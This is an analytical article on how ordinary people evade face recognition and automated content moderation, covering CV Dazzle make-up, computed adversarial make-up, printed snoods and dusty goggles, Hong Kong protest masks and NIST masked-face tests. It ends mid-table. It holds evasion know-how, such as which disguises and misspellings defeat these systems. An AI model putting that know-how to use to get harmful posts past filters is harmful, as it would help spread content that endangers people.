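# Grassroots evasion of AI surveillance and moderation, and what it shows about robustness

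## How recognition and moderation systems work and where people can interfere

Grassroots evasion of AI surveillance and moderation is the effort of ordinary people to keep automated systems from identifying them or suppressing what they post. They mostly use cheap methods, such as face paint, masks, printed clothing, altered photographs, misspellings and code words. The operator is whoever runs the system, such as a police force, a platform or a camera company. The evader is a person who changes their appearance, images or wording so that the system misses or misjudges them.

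Engineers discuss the same contest in terms of robustness, which is how well a machine-learning system keeps working when its inputs differ from the examples it learned its rules from. Those differences can be accidental, such as bad lighting, or introduced deliberately by a person.

People evade surveillance and moderation for different reasons. Some want privacy on the way to a demonstration, and some want to talk about a suicide in the family without having the post removed. Others sell drugs or encourage self-harm. The same techniques work for all of them, so a misspelling that gets a post about grief past a filter will also get a dangerous post past it.

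### Face recognition, step by step

A face recognition system turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with others. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a camera and four processing steps, and an evader has to disrupt only one of them.

Distance, poor light or a steep camera angle can ruin the image before any software runs. A person can interfere at this stage by looking down at a phone at the right moment. Some operators add infrared or depth sensors, which can expose tricks that work in an ordinary photograph.

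The next step is face detection, in which the software finds a face in the image and draws a box around it, without establishing whose face it is. Shadow, an unusual expression or a partial covering can make detection fail, which leaves the later steps with no face to process. The artist Adam Harvey aimed his face-paint project at this step. In *CV Dazzle*, he complains that writers keep confusing detection with recognition, although a design that defeats one may not affect the other. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) gives a practical reason to prefer that a system fail at detection rather than recognition. If a social network detects a face but cannot identify it, it may ask the uploader's friends, who then supply the name.

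Alignment locates the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to create a standard frontal view. It can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs, records searches that stopped with an "eyes not found" error. In other searches, a small face in the background produced a false match. The software lets a user mark the eyes by hand and search again, so a failure at this step may only delay an operator who is interested in a particular picture.

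Then a neural network converts the aligned face into a feature vector, typically 512 to 2,048 numbers long. Developers train the network on millions of labelled faces so that photographs of the same person give similar vectors and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021, *SoK*). Failures at this stage are hard to notice because the system still finds a face and computes a vector, but the vector lies too far from the person's other vectors or too close to a stranger's. Because training is so expensive, many companies and agencies license a finished network, so one weakness can appear in many systems.

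Finally, the system measures the distance between the new vector and stored ones. Verification, such as unlocking a phone, compares a face with a single stored one, while identification, such as scanning a crowd, compares each face with a whole database. Most evaders worry about identification.

People can also interfere with the database itself. Its pictures come from driving licences, custody records and social media; Clearview AI, a private American company, collected more than three billion images from the web. Some people alter their photographs before a company collects them, to try to corrupt the stored vector so that a later, unaltered picture will not match it. This plan is weak because operators can get other pictures. As Wenger and colleagues note, some operators add newly captured images to the database, and a single unaltered one may repair the record.

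### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The comparison yields a score, and the system declares a match if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A false negative occurs when a person on the list walks by without triggering an alert. A false positive is an alert on someone who is not on the list. In tests that compare pairs of photographs, the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that the system fails to match.

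The scores below are invented. Five people walk past a camera, and the operator can choose among three thresholds.

| Passer-by | On the watchlist? | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, bare face | Yes | 0.88 | Alert, correct | Alert, correct | Alert, correct |
| Cleo, resembles a wanted woman | No | 0.71 | False positive | False positive | No alert, correct |
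| Ben, cap and sunglasses | Yes | 0.66 | Alert, correct | Alert, correct | Miss |
| Eve, scarf over nose and mouth | Yes | 0.55 | Alert, correct | Miss | Miss |
| Dan, nobody in particular | No | 0.53 | False positive | No alert, correct | No alert, correct |

At a threshold of 0.50, the operator catches all three wanted people but also stops two innocent ones. At 0.80, the operator stops no innocent people but misses two of the three wanted ones. No threshold classifies everyone correctly, because Cleo, who is innocent, scores higher than Ben, who is wanted. Eve's scarf only had to bring her score below the threshold, not make her unrecognisable. If the operator lowers the threshold to catch her, Dan is stopped too, although he is innocent.

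Measured systems behave the same way. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, with a watchlist of about 180,000 pictures. At a threshold of 45 the software recognised volunteers on the list in 93.8% of their passes. With the volunteers' own pictures off the list, it raised a false alert in 1.20% of passes. At 63 the false alerts vanished and recognition fell to 83.1%. The custody-photograph software showed a steeper trade in the National Physical Laboratory's earlier test: 91.9% correct and no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, against 99.8% correct and 32.6% false positives at 0.70. (Each product has its own scale, so 63 on one and 0.90 on the other are not comparable.)

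The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. The laboratory expects a list one tenth as long to produce about one tenth as many, so an operator who adds names must either accept more false alerts or raise the threshold.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that British police chiefs raised the threshold for custody-photograph searches after tests showed more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. A threshold is a poor guide to what a system can do because it depends on how many mistakes of each kind the operator will accept, which can change within weeks.

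According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator checks the candidates that a custody-photograph search returns, and an investigating officer checks them again. These checks can remove false positives, but they cannot identify a wanted person whom the software left off the list.

Misses are also hard to count. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The force put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Both figures are very good, but neither measures how many wanted people passed without an alert. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) explains that to measure misses, a force has to send known people past the camera and count how often the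 system recognises them. The laboratory's volunteers did this, but they were told to walk normally and keep their eyes off their phones. Some wore sunhats and sunglasses against the July sun, but nobody was trying to avoid recognition, so the 83–94% recognition rate describes only people who are not evading the system.

### Text and video moderation

Moderation systems also use scores and thresholds, but they process text, audio and video. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), automated checks run before a post appears. If they find nothing, the post goes up. If they find a likely violation, the system removes the post when its confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a human moderator.

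The simplest check is a keyword list. It catches only the listed words and variants, so a new misspelling gets through until a person or program adds it. It also flags innocent uses of a listed word. A trained classifier handles both problems better because it learns from many labelled examples to score new posts by their similarity to past violations. It can still miss new kinds of violation, because a post that resembles none of the training examples gets a low score.

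Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can often work out what an unfamiliar word stands for from its context, but they are expensive to run on everything. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok engineers dealt with the cost. A cheap first filter compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and screens out 97.5% of the traffic. A large model that handles both pictures and text then scores "yes" and "no" as answers to whether each remaining video breaks a rule. If the raw scores are *a* and *b*, the probability of "yes" is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), and the operator sets a threshold on that probability.

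In live trials on twelve kinds of violation, the arrangement increased enforcement volume by 41%, at 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on every video. Wang and colleagues concede that the first filter can still miss violations. The large model may be very hard to fool, but an evader can avoid it with a video that looks unlike every stored example.

Speed is the other difficulty. *VLM as Policy* (2025), which presents a model used at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, says moderation rules lag behind new trends because update cycles are long, and proposes updating the policy from user feedback. Meta (2026) says its newest systems can adapt to fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The company gives early test results for scams and sexual solicitation but none for code words, so the size of any improvement there is unknown.

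Human moderators still handle the last stage of review, but there are fewer of them. Meta reserves some decisions for them, such as appeals against disabled accounts. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models have already taken over half of the company's human review requests. On TikTok, moderators may also check videos because they have drawn many views, so a video that evades automated moderation can still reach a human reviewer if it becomes popular.

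Moderation systems make much the same two kinds of error as face recognition, false positives and misses, but on a larger scale. TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, IT-Online reports. Automation accounted for 178.0 million of the removals, and the platform reinstated 8.8 million videos. The reinstatements give a rough minimum for false positives, since not everyone appeals. These figures don't show how many violating videos TikTok missed.

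TikTok's heaviest penalty for a video is removal. It can also keep the video out of the For You feed, the recommendations through which most strangers would find it, or make it harder to find in search. It can block a hashtag that has become overwhelmingly associated with violations. Users can appeal exclusion from the feed, but it is hard to tell from a view count alone whether TikTok has limited a video's reach or the video is just unpopular.

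That uncertainty leads to folk theories, the shared and usually untested beliefs of users about how a hidden system decides. For example, a creator might say "kill" in a video, get few views and warn others that the word reduces views. They switch to "unalive", an example of algospeak, the altered vocabulary that people use to avoid automated moderation. When some of their videos do well, the theory seems to hold, although nobody has tested it by posting the same video with each word.

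### Hiding, changing and flooding

Evasion takes three main forms. The most direct is to hide the signal, for example by wearing a mask or not mentioning a subject. This can defeat even a very good model because the information it needs is missing. But hiding a message also keeps it from reaching anyone, and covering your face may attract police attention.

People can change the signal so that a machine misclassifies it but other people still understand it. Friends still recognise someone wearing face paint, and readers understand a misspelled word at once. This works because people and machines perceive the signal differently, and operators can reduce that difference by retraining or replacing the model.

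Flooding leaves the original signal in place and surrounds it with false ones. It usually takes many participants, whereas a mask can work for one person alone. People might post harmless pictures under a watched hashtag, or wear shirts covered in printed faces. The aim is to produce so many false alerts that staff stop trusting them or cannot keep up. The College of Policing warns forces about this overload even when nobody is causing it deliberately, and advises keeping false alerts to at most one in a thousand passers-by.

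An adversarial pattern is a design computed to make a particular model err. The usual method starts with an image, calculates which small changes to its pixels would move the model's score toward a wrong answer, applies them and repeats. People have printed the results on glasses, T-shirts and face masks. Petrelli and colleagues point out that designing these patterns takes substantial computing knowledge, which puts them out of reach for most evaders unless someone else sells or shares a finished design.

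A finished design must also transfer, meaning that an evasion made for one model has to work against a different one. Evaders seldom know which model a camera runs, so a pattern that fails to transfer is close to useless on the street. Even a pattern that transfers well may not protect someone the operator is specifically looking for, because the operator can hire an investigator. Wenger and colleagues observe that most tools against face recognition assume an operator who is scanning everybody and has no special interest in the wearer.

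### Five questions for any case

Stories about evasion tend to stop at the clever trick. Five questions make one case comparable with another.

1. What weakness did the evaders use? A failure of detection calls for a different repair than a gap in a keyword list.
2. Did the evasion work, and how did anyone measure that? A controlled trial against the operator's own system counts for far more than a photograph run through a phone app, or a creator's impression of her view counts.
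3. How fast did it spread? A new spelling travels inside the post that uses it. A printed garment has to reach a buyer.
4. How did the operator respond, and how fast? Response time runs from the evasion's public appearance to an effective change by the operator, so an announcement does not stop the clock.
5. What remained afterwards? The trick may die, or survive as a habit long after it has lost its use. The operator's countermeasure may outlast it too, along with whatever false positives it brought.

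## Face paint and home-made disguises against face recognition

The best-known disguise against face recognition is CV Dazzle (Computer Vision Dazzle), a style of make-up and hair that Adam Harvey created in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. He named it after the jagged patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War. The style worked against the face detector that almost everybody used at the time, but most people who later wore it did so after operators had switched to different software.

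### How the old detector found a face

Harvey targeted the Viola-Jones detector, described in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004). It was built for speed and ran at 15 frames per second on an ordinary computer of the time. It uses only patterns of light and dark in greyscale images.

The detector slides a small window across the picture, at many positions and sizes, and checks each window for a face. It does this by adding up the brightness inside pairs of neighbouring rectangles in the window and subtracting one sum from the other. A 24-by-24-pixel window allows about 160,000 such comparisons, and training selects the few that best separate faces from everything else. The first two selected compare the eyes with the cheeks below them and with the bridge of the nose between them, because the eyes are usually darker than both.

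Each chosen comparison votes for or against a face, depending on whether the difference falls on the right side of a cut-off. A vote from a comparison that errs on a share ε of the training examples has the weight log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for an error rate of 10% and about 0.4 for 40%. In the basic version, the window passes if the votes for a face reach half of the total weight. Viola and Jones found error rates of 10–30% for the comparisons chosen early and 40–50% for those chosen late, so much of the decision depends on a few simple facts about eyes, nose and cheeks.

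As an invented example, suppose the cheeks have an average brightness of 150 and the eyes 90, and the rule requires the cheeks to be at least 30 brighter. A bare face passes easily, with a difference of 60. Dark paint on the cheeks and pale paint around the eyes might change the figures to 80 and 140. The face would then fail the rule, and one of the most heavily weighted votes would count against detecting a face.

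Viola and Jones also arranged the votes in a cascade, a series of tests that starts with a very quick one and gets more demanding. Their full cascade had 38 stages. The software rejects a window as soon as it fails any stage. This made the detector fast, because most of any picture is background, such as wall or sky, which the first stages reject. It also helped evaders, because a painted face needs to fail only one stage, though it has to do so in every overlapping window that might catch it.

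### Harvey's five looks

Harvey first used a search program to find the image that the detector scored most highly as a face. That image showed that the detector relied heavily on dark eye regions, left-right symmetry, a steady nose bridge and a shadow under the nose. The designs countered these features by covering the nose bridge with hair, applying paint in tones that contrasted with the skin, and making the two sides of the face look different.

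Harvey then ran photographs of five looks through four ready-made versions of the detector from OpenCV, a free software library. Three versions detect faces seen from the front, and the fourth detects faces seen from the side.

| Look | Frontal, default | Frontal, "alt" | Frontal, "alt2" | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
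| 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Nineteen of the 20 tests came out in Harvey's favour, and anyone can repeat them because Harvey published the code. However, the tests used posed photographs with passport-style lighting, and Harvey warns that overhead light moves the shadows and changes the outcome. The profile column is weaker evidence than the other three, since a detector trained on side views has little reason to react to a face seen from the front. The tests still support the main claim that hair and make-up alone could stop the leading face detector of 2010 from detecting a face.

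### The paint spread after the detector had gone

The first pictures appeared in an art and fashion magazine in 2010. In December 2013 the *New York Times* commissioned a new look for a feature on face recognition, which brought the style to a large audience at about the time it stopped working. Harvey estimates that security companies abandoned the Viola-Jones detector between 2013 and 2016. Biometric Update's *Fashion and makeup designed to throw off biometric algorithms* quotes an earlier notice on the project's site that put the detector's period of wide use at 2010 to 2015.

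In a notice, Harvey attributes the change to the spread of neural networks, which learn their own features from large numbers of pictures instead of relying on a short list of light-and-dark comparisons. The paint doesn't seem to have prompted operators to make the change. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the first five looks.

Four artists in London founded the Dazzle Club in August 2019, according to the club, after the developer of the King's Cross estate admitted to using face recognition there. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Face masks to decoy t-shirts* (2019) describes an early walk through the area by people with blue, red and black stripes on their faces. The club held monthly silent walks for two years, and the BBC, *Vogue* and Reuters covered it.

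The largest wave came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. According to Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will*, instructions circulated on social media, including a screenshot of tips to cover part of the nose bridge and use colours that contrast with the skin. These match the style tips Harvey posted in 2010. By June 2020 the project's site carried a note that the tips might not work against neural networks, which a screenshot could easily leave out.

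Members of the Dazzle Club were candid when protesters wrote to ask whether the paint was a good idea, and told Nylon (2020) that Harvey's designs were "unlikely to work" on current systems. But L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* found tutorials circulating again on YouTube, TikTok and Twitter during the protests against immigration raids, some 15 years after the first design.

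### Why wearers could not tell

A walker who passed a police camera in face paint without incident could not tell whether the paint had worked. Presumably few of the walkers were on a watchlist, so most would not have triggered an alert even without paint. London's police also said they deleted every unmatched image immediately, so there was no record to check.

The wearers also could not test the paint in advance. Georgina Rowlands, one of the Dazzle Club's founders, told The World that they had no access to the software the police used, "so we haven't been able to test it just yet" (*London's Dazzle Club uses makeup to protest police use of facial recognition*, 2020).

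At a walk in Deptford, south-east London, people tested their face paint on their phones, adding more until Snapchat's face filters stopped responding, according to a Coda Story reporter who joined in. *The Makeup Disrupting Protest Surveillance Tech* (Oshinsky, 2020), a guide on a beauty site, reports that the group's members spent up to 40 minutes on these checks before a walk. It advises readers to keep experimenting until Instagram's filters no longer work on them.

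Phones are an unreliable test of whether face paint works against police face recognition, because they run different software for a different job. A face filter only has to find a face and place ears on it. Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone, uses a depth sensor, and there is good reason for it to be strict, since letting a stranger in is worse than making the owner type a passcode. A police search can use a looser threshold because an officer looks at the results. Paint that keeps a phone locked may therefore do nothing against a search of custody photographs. The reporter for Vice (2020) found that her painted face would not unlock her iPhone, but Rowlands admitted in the article that newer iPhones were much more likely to recognise a face through the make-up.

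The other problem is that anyone who keeps changing a design until a device fails will probably get a failure eventually, and it may depend on the lighting in the room. Martayla Poellinitz, a make-up artist in Pittsburgh, failed several times to fool her iPhone in June 2020 before she succeeded by sticking on large gems, which caught the light until, as she told Oshinsky, "my camera started going haywire". A sound test would then have tried the finished design again, in other light and on other software.

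Harvey objected to phone tests at the time. The June 2020 version of the project's site, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), warns twice that holding a look up to an iPhone or Android phone "does not answer" whether it works, and proposes asking instead, "does design X work against algorithm Y?" That is a better question, but a protester could know only the design, not the algorithm.

Harvey's own wording probably added to the confusion. A thesis page from 2010 advertised "scientifically proven looks" that would prevent "face detection, tracking and recognition", although the designs targeted only detection. On the 2020 site, Harvey answers the question "Does CV Dazzle still work?" with "Yes", before explaining that this depends on the algorithm. Harvey meant that the method of designing against a known detector still works, but a reader who had just seen the photographs would naturally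 assume that the looks in them still worked.

The wearers also had some reason to doubt the cameras' accuracy. Pete Fussey, a surveillance researcher at the University of Essex, observed six of the London police trials and could verify only eight of 42 alerts as correct. Emily Roderick, another of the club's founders, told Coda Story that "these systems are still quite stupid". But Fussey's figure measures the accuracy of the alerts, not how often the cameras missed someone they should have flagged.

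Some of the walkers may not have minded much if the paint didn't hide them. The club describes its walks as a way of drawing attention to surveillance, and a silent line of people with striped faces does that whether or not cameras can detect them. One first-time walker told The World that it seemed "a really nice way" of pushing back. The paint still worked as a protest, which largely explains why people kept wearing it after it stopped working as a disguise.

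### Make-up computed for one face

Harvey's method can, in principle, produce new designs for new software. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tried a similar method against a neural network, using make-up that would pass as ordinary.

The researchers tried to prevent face recognition, but not face detection, with make-up. They designed it using FaceNet and tested it on another network, ArcFace, to see whether it would transfer. For each participant, they computed a heat map of the areas that mattered most to FaceNet's decision and added digital make-up there, in everyday browns and lip colours. They repeated this until FaceNet no longer recognised the person in the picture. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the person's face.

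Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, walked down a corridor past two cameras. Each person did this three times, once without make-up, once with the computed make-up, and once with random make-up of similar or greater intensity. The team measured how often the system recognised the person in frames where it had detected a face.

| Participants | No make-up | Random make-up | Computed make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
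| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The random make-up is the important comparison because it is closest to what people would apply themselves. It lowered recognition somewhat, but probably not enough to prevent an alert. The system raised an alert after recognising someone in seven frames, and the cameras recorded ten frames a second. If the system detected a face in every frame and the seven did not have to be consecutive, a person with random make-up would set off an alert after about two seconds on average. With the computed make-up it would take nearly a minute, which is longer than it takes to walk down a corridor.

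Make-up could still defeat a neural network in 2021, and a design developed on one model also worked against another. But the experiment was small, and the target was weak by later standards, since it missed bare faces in more than half of the frames. The method also requires programming skill, a suitable stand-in for the target model and a professional make-up artist. Guetta told Communications of the ACM that such make-up "may not be common in the real world" because a natural-looking result is hard to produce.

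### From 120 ideas to ten disguises

Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers, who had no briefing on how face recognition software worked, what they would do to avoid being recognised. A two-hour workshop produced 120 ideas. In the spring of 2021, the researchers mocked up 50 of them and tried them on themselves against DeepFace, a free face recognition program. Nineteen worked on every combination of camera and model they tested.

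Most of the make-up failed, possibly because make-up tends to emphasise facial features, but one geometric design succeeded. False noses and chins also failed, as did masks that left the eyes and nose bridge visible. Everything that worked hid the eyes and nose bridge, the same region Harvey had singled out in a different kind of software.

The team then built seven disguises for other people to wear. Three were snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The fourth was a pair of dusty safety goggles, which a researcher suggested after failing to unlock a phone while wearing them. The other three were glasses that shone light at the camera, a straw "halo hat" with white lamps under the brim, and a "rainbow hat" that threw moving colours on the face. These three were tested with their lights on and off, which made ten disguised conditions, plus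 an eleventh with no disguise.

In a first trial, 14 white participants walked through a hall, a corridor and a control gate like those at passport checks. The software recognised every bare face at the gate. It did much worse in the hall, where the camera looked down from a corner, and in the corridor, where spotlights made the light uneven. The researchers chose the gate for the main experiment because the software performed best there.

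The study classed its 39 participants as white (22), brown (nine, all from India) or black (eight, all from Nigeria). The researchers ran the resulting 429 videos through 54 configurations of DeepFace, each a different combination of detector, recognition model and distance measure. The software matched each frame to a person, and the person matched to the most frames counted as the identification for the whole video. The scores below are the share of videos identified correctly.

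| Condition, 2023 | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Halo hat, unlit | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Halo hat, lit | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Glasses, unlit | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Glasses, lit | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Rainbow hat, unlit | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Rainbow hat, lit | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Dusty goggles | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
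| Snood with blobs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Snood with lines | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

These figures show the software at its best, because the table gives the top result from 54 configurations for each disguise and group. A real operator would have to pick one configuration and keep it, and many of them recognised nobody in a snood.

Petrelli and colleagues conclude that both lit hats made black participants easier to recognise, presumably because the light brought out their features. The scores support this only for the rainbow hat, and only in comparison with the same hat unlit; bare faces were easier to recognise than either. With eight people in the group, the rise from 0.62 unlit to 0.75 lit is one person. The lit rainbow hat also scored higher than the unlit one among white and brown participants, again by about one person in each group. The simplest explanation is that the hat itself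 hid faces and its lights did not help. The halo hat is better evidence for designing with skin colour in mind. Its white light washed out the nose and outline of pale faces and lowered the score for white participants from 0.82 to 0.55, a much larger drop than in the other groups.

### The same videos a year later

In January 2024 the team ran the same videos through three newer models. The people, disguises and lighting were identical, so any change in the results came from the software. This makes the comparison a very clean measure of how well the disguises hold up against newer models.

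Most of the disguises became less effective over time. For white participants, the best score against the crossed snood rose from 0.48 to 0.95. Against the lined snood, the strongest disguise of 2023, it rose from 0.18 to 0.76. Even a single fixed configuration of QMagFace, a new model built to cope with poor images, reached 0.62. As far as the study reports, none of these models had been trained on the snoods. They had become better at recognizing people from part of a face, which weakened the disguises as a side effect, much as had happened with Harvey's.

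Newer software does not weaken every disguise. Among white participants, the best score against the lit halo hat fell from 0.55 to 0.45 with newer software.

In the earlier tests, the software had to choose only among the 39 participants. To make the task more realistic, the researchers added 3,000 strangers to the database and ran the fixed QMagFace configuration again.

| Condition, QMagFace | White, 39 faces | White, 3,000 added | Brown, 39 faces | Brown, 3,000 added | Black, 39 faces | Black, 3,000 added |
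|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Snood with crosses | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Snood with blobs | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Snood with lines | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Dusty goggles | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Halo hat, lit | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

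Recognition of bare faces hardly worsened with a longer list of suspects. But for white participants, the score fell back to 0.68 with the crossed snood and to 0.20 with the lined snood, the latter close to its 2023 level. The features the software can detect through a snood may be enough to distinguish one person from 38 others but still match several people among 3,000. Much of the apparent progress against disguises therefore depended on a very short list of suspects. Police watchlists and custody databases are far longer, which should make a person in a snood harder to identify.

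The goggles did best in this last test, with no score above 0.24 in any group. They require no electronics or knowledge of computing.

The model mattered as much as the disguise. With the small database, this QMagFace configuration recognised none of the black participants in the lined snood, while ElasticFace, another new model, recognised 62% of them from the same videos.

When face recognition fails to recognise a disguised person, it may name someone else instead. It wrongly named one participant, a bearded man from India, 55 times in the 2023 videos of undisguised white participants and about 950 times when they wore disguises. There were ten disguised conditions for every undisguised one, so the rate rose from 55 to about 95 per condition. The increase is still an unpleasant side effect for the man, who has what the researchers call a "common face".

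Petrelli and colleagues tested no commercial system, because they had promised participants that the videos would stay on their own machines. They acknowledge that commercial products perform better. They also used a high-quality streaming camera instead of real CCTV, and replaced the ultraviolet lamps and face projector that had done well in the laboratory with weaker, more wearable lights. They later considered that replacement a mistake. The scores therefore rank the disguises and show how they age, but they don't predict how the disguises would perform against the cameras on a police van.

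### Standing out to people

The most common criticism of dazzle make-up is that it draws attention to the wearer, a point John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, made to Communications of the ACM. Erik Learned-Miller, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, likened the look to that of "a mime artist". He added that a face is only one clue to a person's identity, alongside hair, phone records and card payments.

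The Dazzle Club's experience partly supports this. When the group walked through Canary Wharf, a privately guarded business district, Rowlands wrote that its arrival set off "a flurry of radio calls", and the walkers were stopped several times. In east London, one newcomer who had expected heckling found that people ignored her. The risk depends on who is watching, which at a protest includes the police. L.A. Taco also reports that tear gas and pepper spray cling to make-up and become harder to wash off.

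Harvey's usual defence is that CV Dazzle is "a technique, not a specific pattern", like military camouflage, which changes with the terrain. This is a fair answer to people who try a 2010 look on a 2020 phone and declare the idea dead. Guetta and colleagues showed that someone who designs for neural networks can still beat one with make-up that nobody would notice. But protesters had the old patterns. Using the technique requires a model to design against and the skill to do it, and each new design needs testing again when the operator changes software. Harvey made two new looks for neural networks in 2020, but he has not published a results table for them as he did for the first five.

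Magee doubts that even a working design would last, because developers can add pictures of it to the training data. Harvey suspected in 2020 that this had already happened to the published looks, and asked people not to post their own on Instagram or Facebook. By December 2021 Harvey had gone further, telling HOLO in *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021) that attacking neural networks "makes them stronger". Harvey had earlier rejected the complaint that personal camouflage was too individualistic. When protesters asked about face paint in June 2020, Harvey told them they could "just wear a mask now", which was "much easier".

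## Face masks in Hong Kong and in the pandemic

Harvey's advice to "just wear a mask" was easy to follow in June 2020, when many people around the world were already wearing one. A mask hides the mouth, the cheeks and usually most of the nose. It costs almost nothing, and the wearer doesn't need to know how the software works. Developers' response to masks is also better measured than their response to any other evasion, because a US government laboratory was already testing face recognition when the pandemic began.

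### Hong Kong, 2019

Protesters in Hong Kong had taken up masks a year earlier. Their marches began in June 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and went on for months. Many marchers wore surgical masks, or goggles and respirators. This gear also protected them from tear gas, so a photograph of a masked crowd doesn't show how many people wore it to avoid cameras. Protesters also opened umbrellas to block the view from above while others changed clothes, and shone laser pointers at police officers and camera lenses. A strong enough laser floods a camera's sensor with light, so the software gets no usable picture.

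On 24 August 2019, protesters in the district of Kwun Tong attacked "smart" lampposts fitted with cameras. The government had installed about 50 of them and said they were for collecting data on traffic, weather and air quality. It denied that they could recognise faces. The protesters sawed through one lamppost and pulled it down with ropes, and they damaged 19 others.

The denial may well have been true, but it didn't settle the protesters' worries. Police can later run face recognition software on pictures from a camera that doesn't have it. The government already had a photograph of nearly every adult resident from the compulsory identity card. Many protesters also feared that footage would reach the mainland, where police used face recognition widely.

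Much less is on record about what Hong Kong's own police did. Bloomberg reported in October 2019 that they had had access since at least 2016 to software that could match faces in video against a police database, but that it was unclear whether they were using it on the protests. We therefore can't tell whether the masks worked against face recognition. The more than 10,000 arrests over the protests don't settle the question, because police can arrest people at the scene without using software to identify them.

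### A ban instead of better software

On 4 October 2019 Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, responded by using a 1922 emergency law to ban face coverings at public gatherings. The ban had exceptions for medical, religious and professional reasons, and the maximum penalty was a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000.

A mask ban has advantages for an operator. It applies to every kind of mask, whatever the software can do, and it gives officers a reason to stop anyone wearing one. Hong Kong's ban also came into force within hours, just under four months after the first huge march. However, a ban depends on having enough officers to enforce it, and thousands of people marched in masks that same night.

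The High Court ruled the mask ban unconstitutional in November 2019. In April 2020 the Court of Appeal restored it for unauthorised gatherings but not for lawful ones, and in December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal upheld it for both. By then the government was also requiring people to wear masks in public because of COVID-19.

### How NIST tested masks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs a standing test of face recognition programs that developers submit. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in July 2020, reports how 89 of these programs performed on masked faces. Developers had submitted them before mid-March and had not expected them to be tested on masked faces.

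The researchers had no large collection of photos of people in masks, so they drew masks digitally onto existing photos. The test used about one million portraits from applications for immigration benefits and 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers at the US border. The free program Dlib marked 68 points on each traveller's face, and the researchers' software connected some of these points to form a solid shape over the lower face. The shapes were either wide, reaching across the cheeks, or round, like an N95 respirator. The top edge sat below the nose ("low"), partway up it ("medium") or near the eyes ("high"). The first report used light blue and black masks, and the second added red and white.

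Each program then compared photos of masked travellers with unmasked portraits, in about 3.2 million pairs showing the same person and 200 million showing different people. Ngan and colleagues set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 100,000 of the different-person pairs when nobody wore a mask. A pair got a low score if the program failed to find a face, so the false non-match rates include failures of detection as well as recognition.

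Without masks, the best programs failed to match about 0.3% of pairs of photos of the same person. With the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face, the best failed on about 5%. Many others did far worse, and some that failed on fewer than 1% of unmasked faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. The median program failed about 10 times as often with a low mask as with no mask, 25 times as often with a medium one and 36 times as often with a high one.

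The table gives false non-match rates for one of the strongest older programs, from the Chinese company DeepGlint, and for two versions from Idemia, a large French supplier.

| Mask | DeepGlint, Nov 2019 | Idemia, Oct 2019 | Idemia, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
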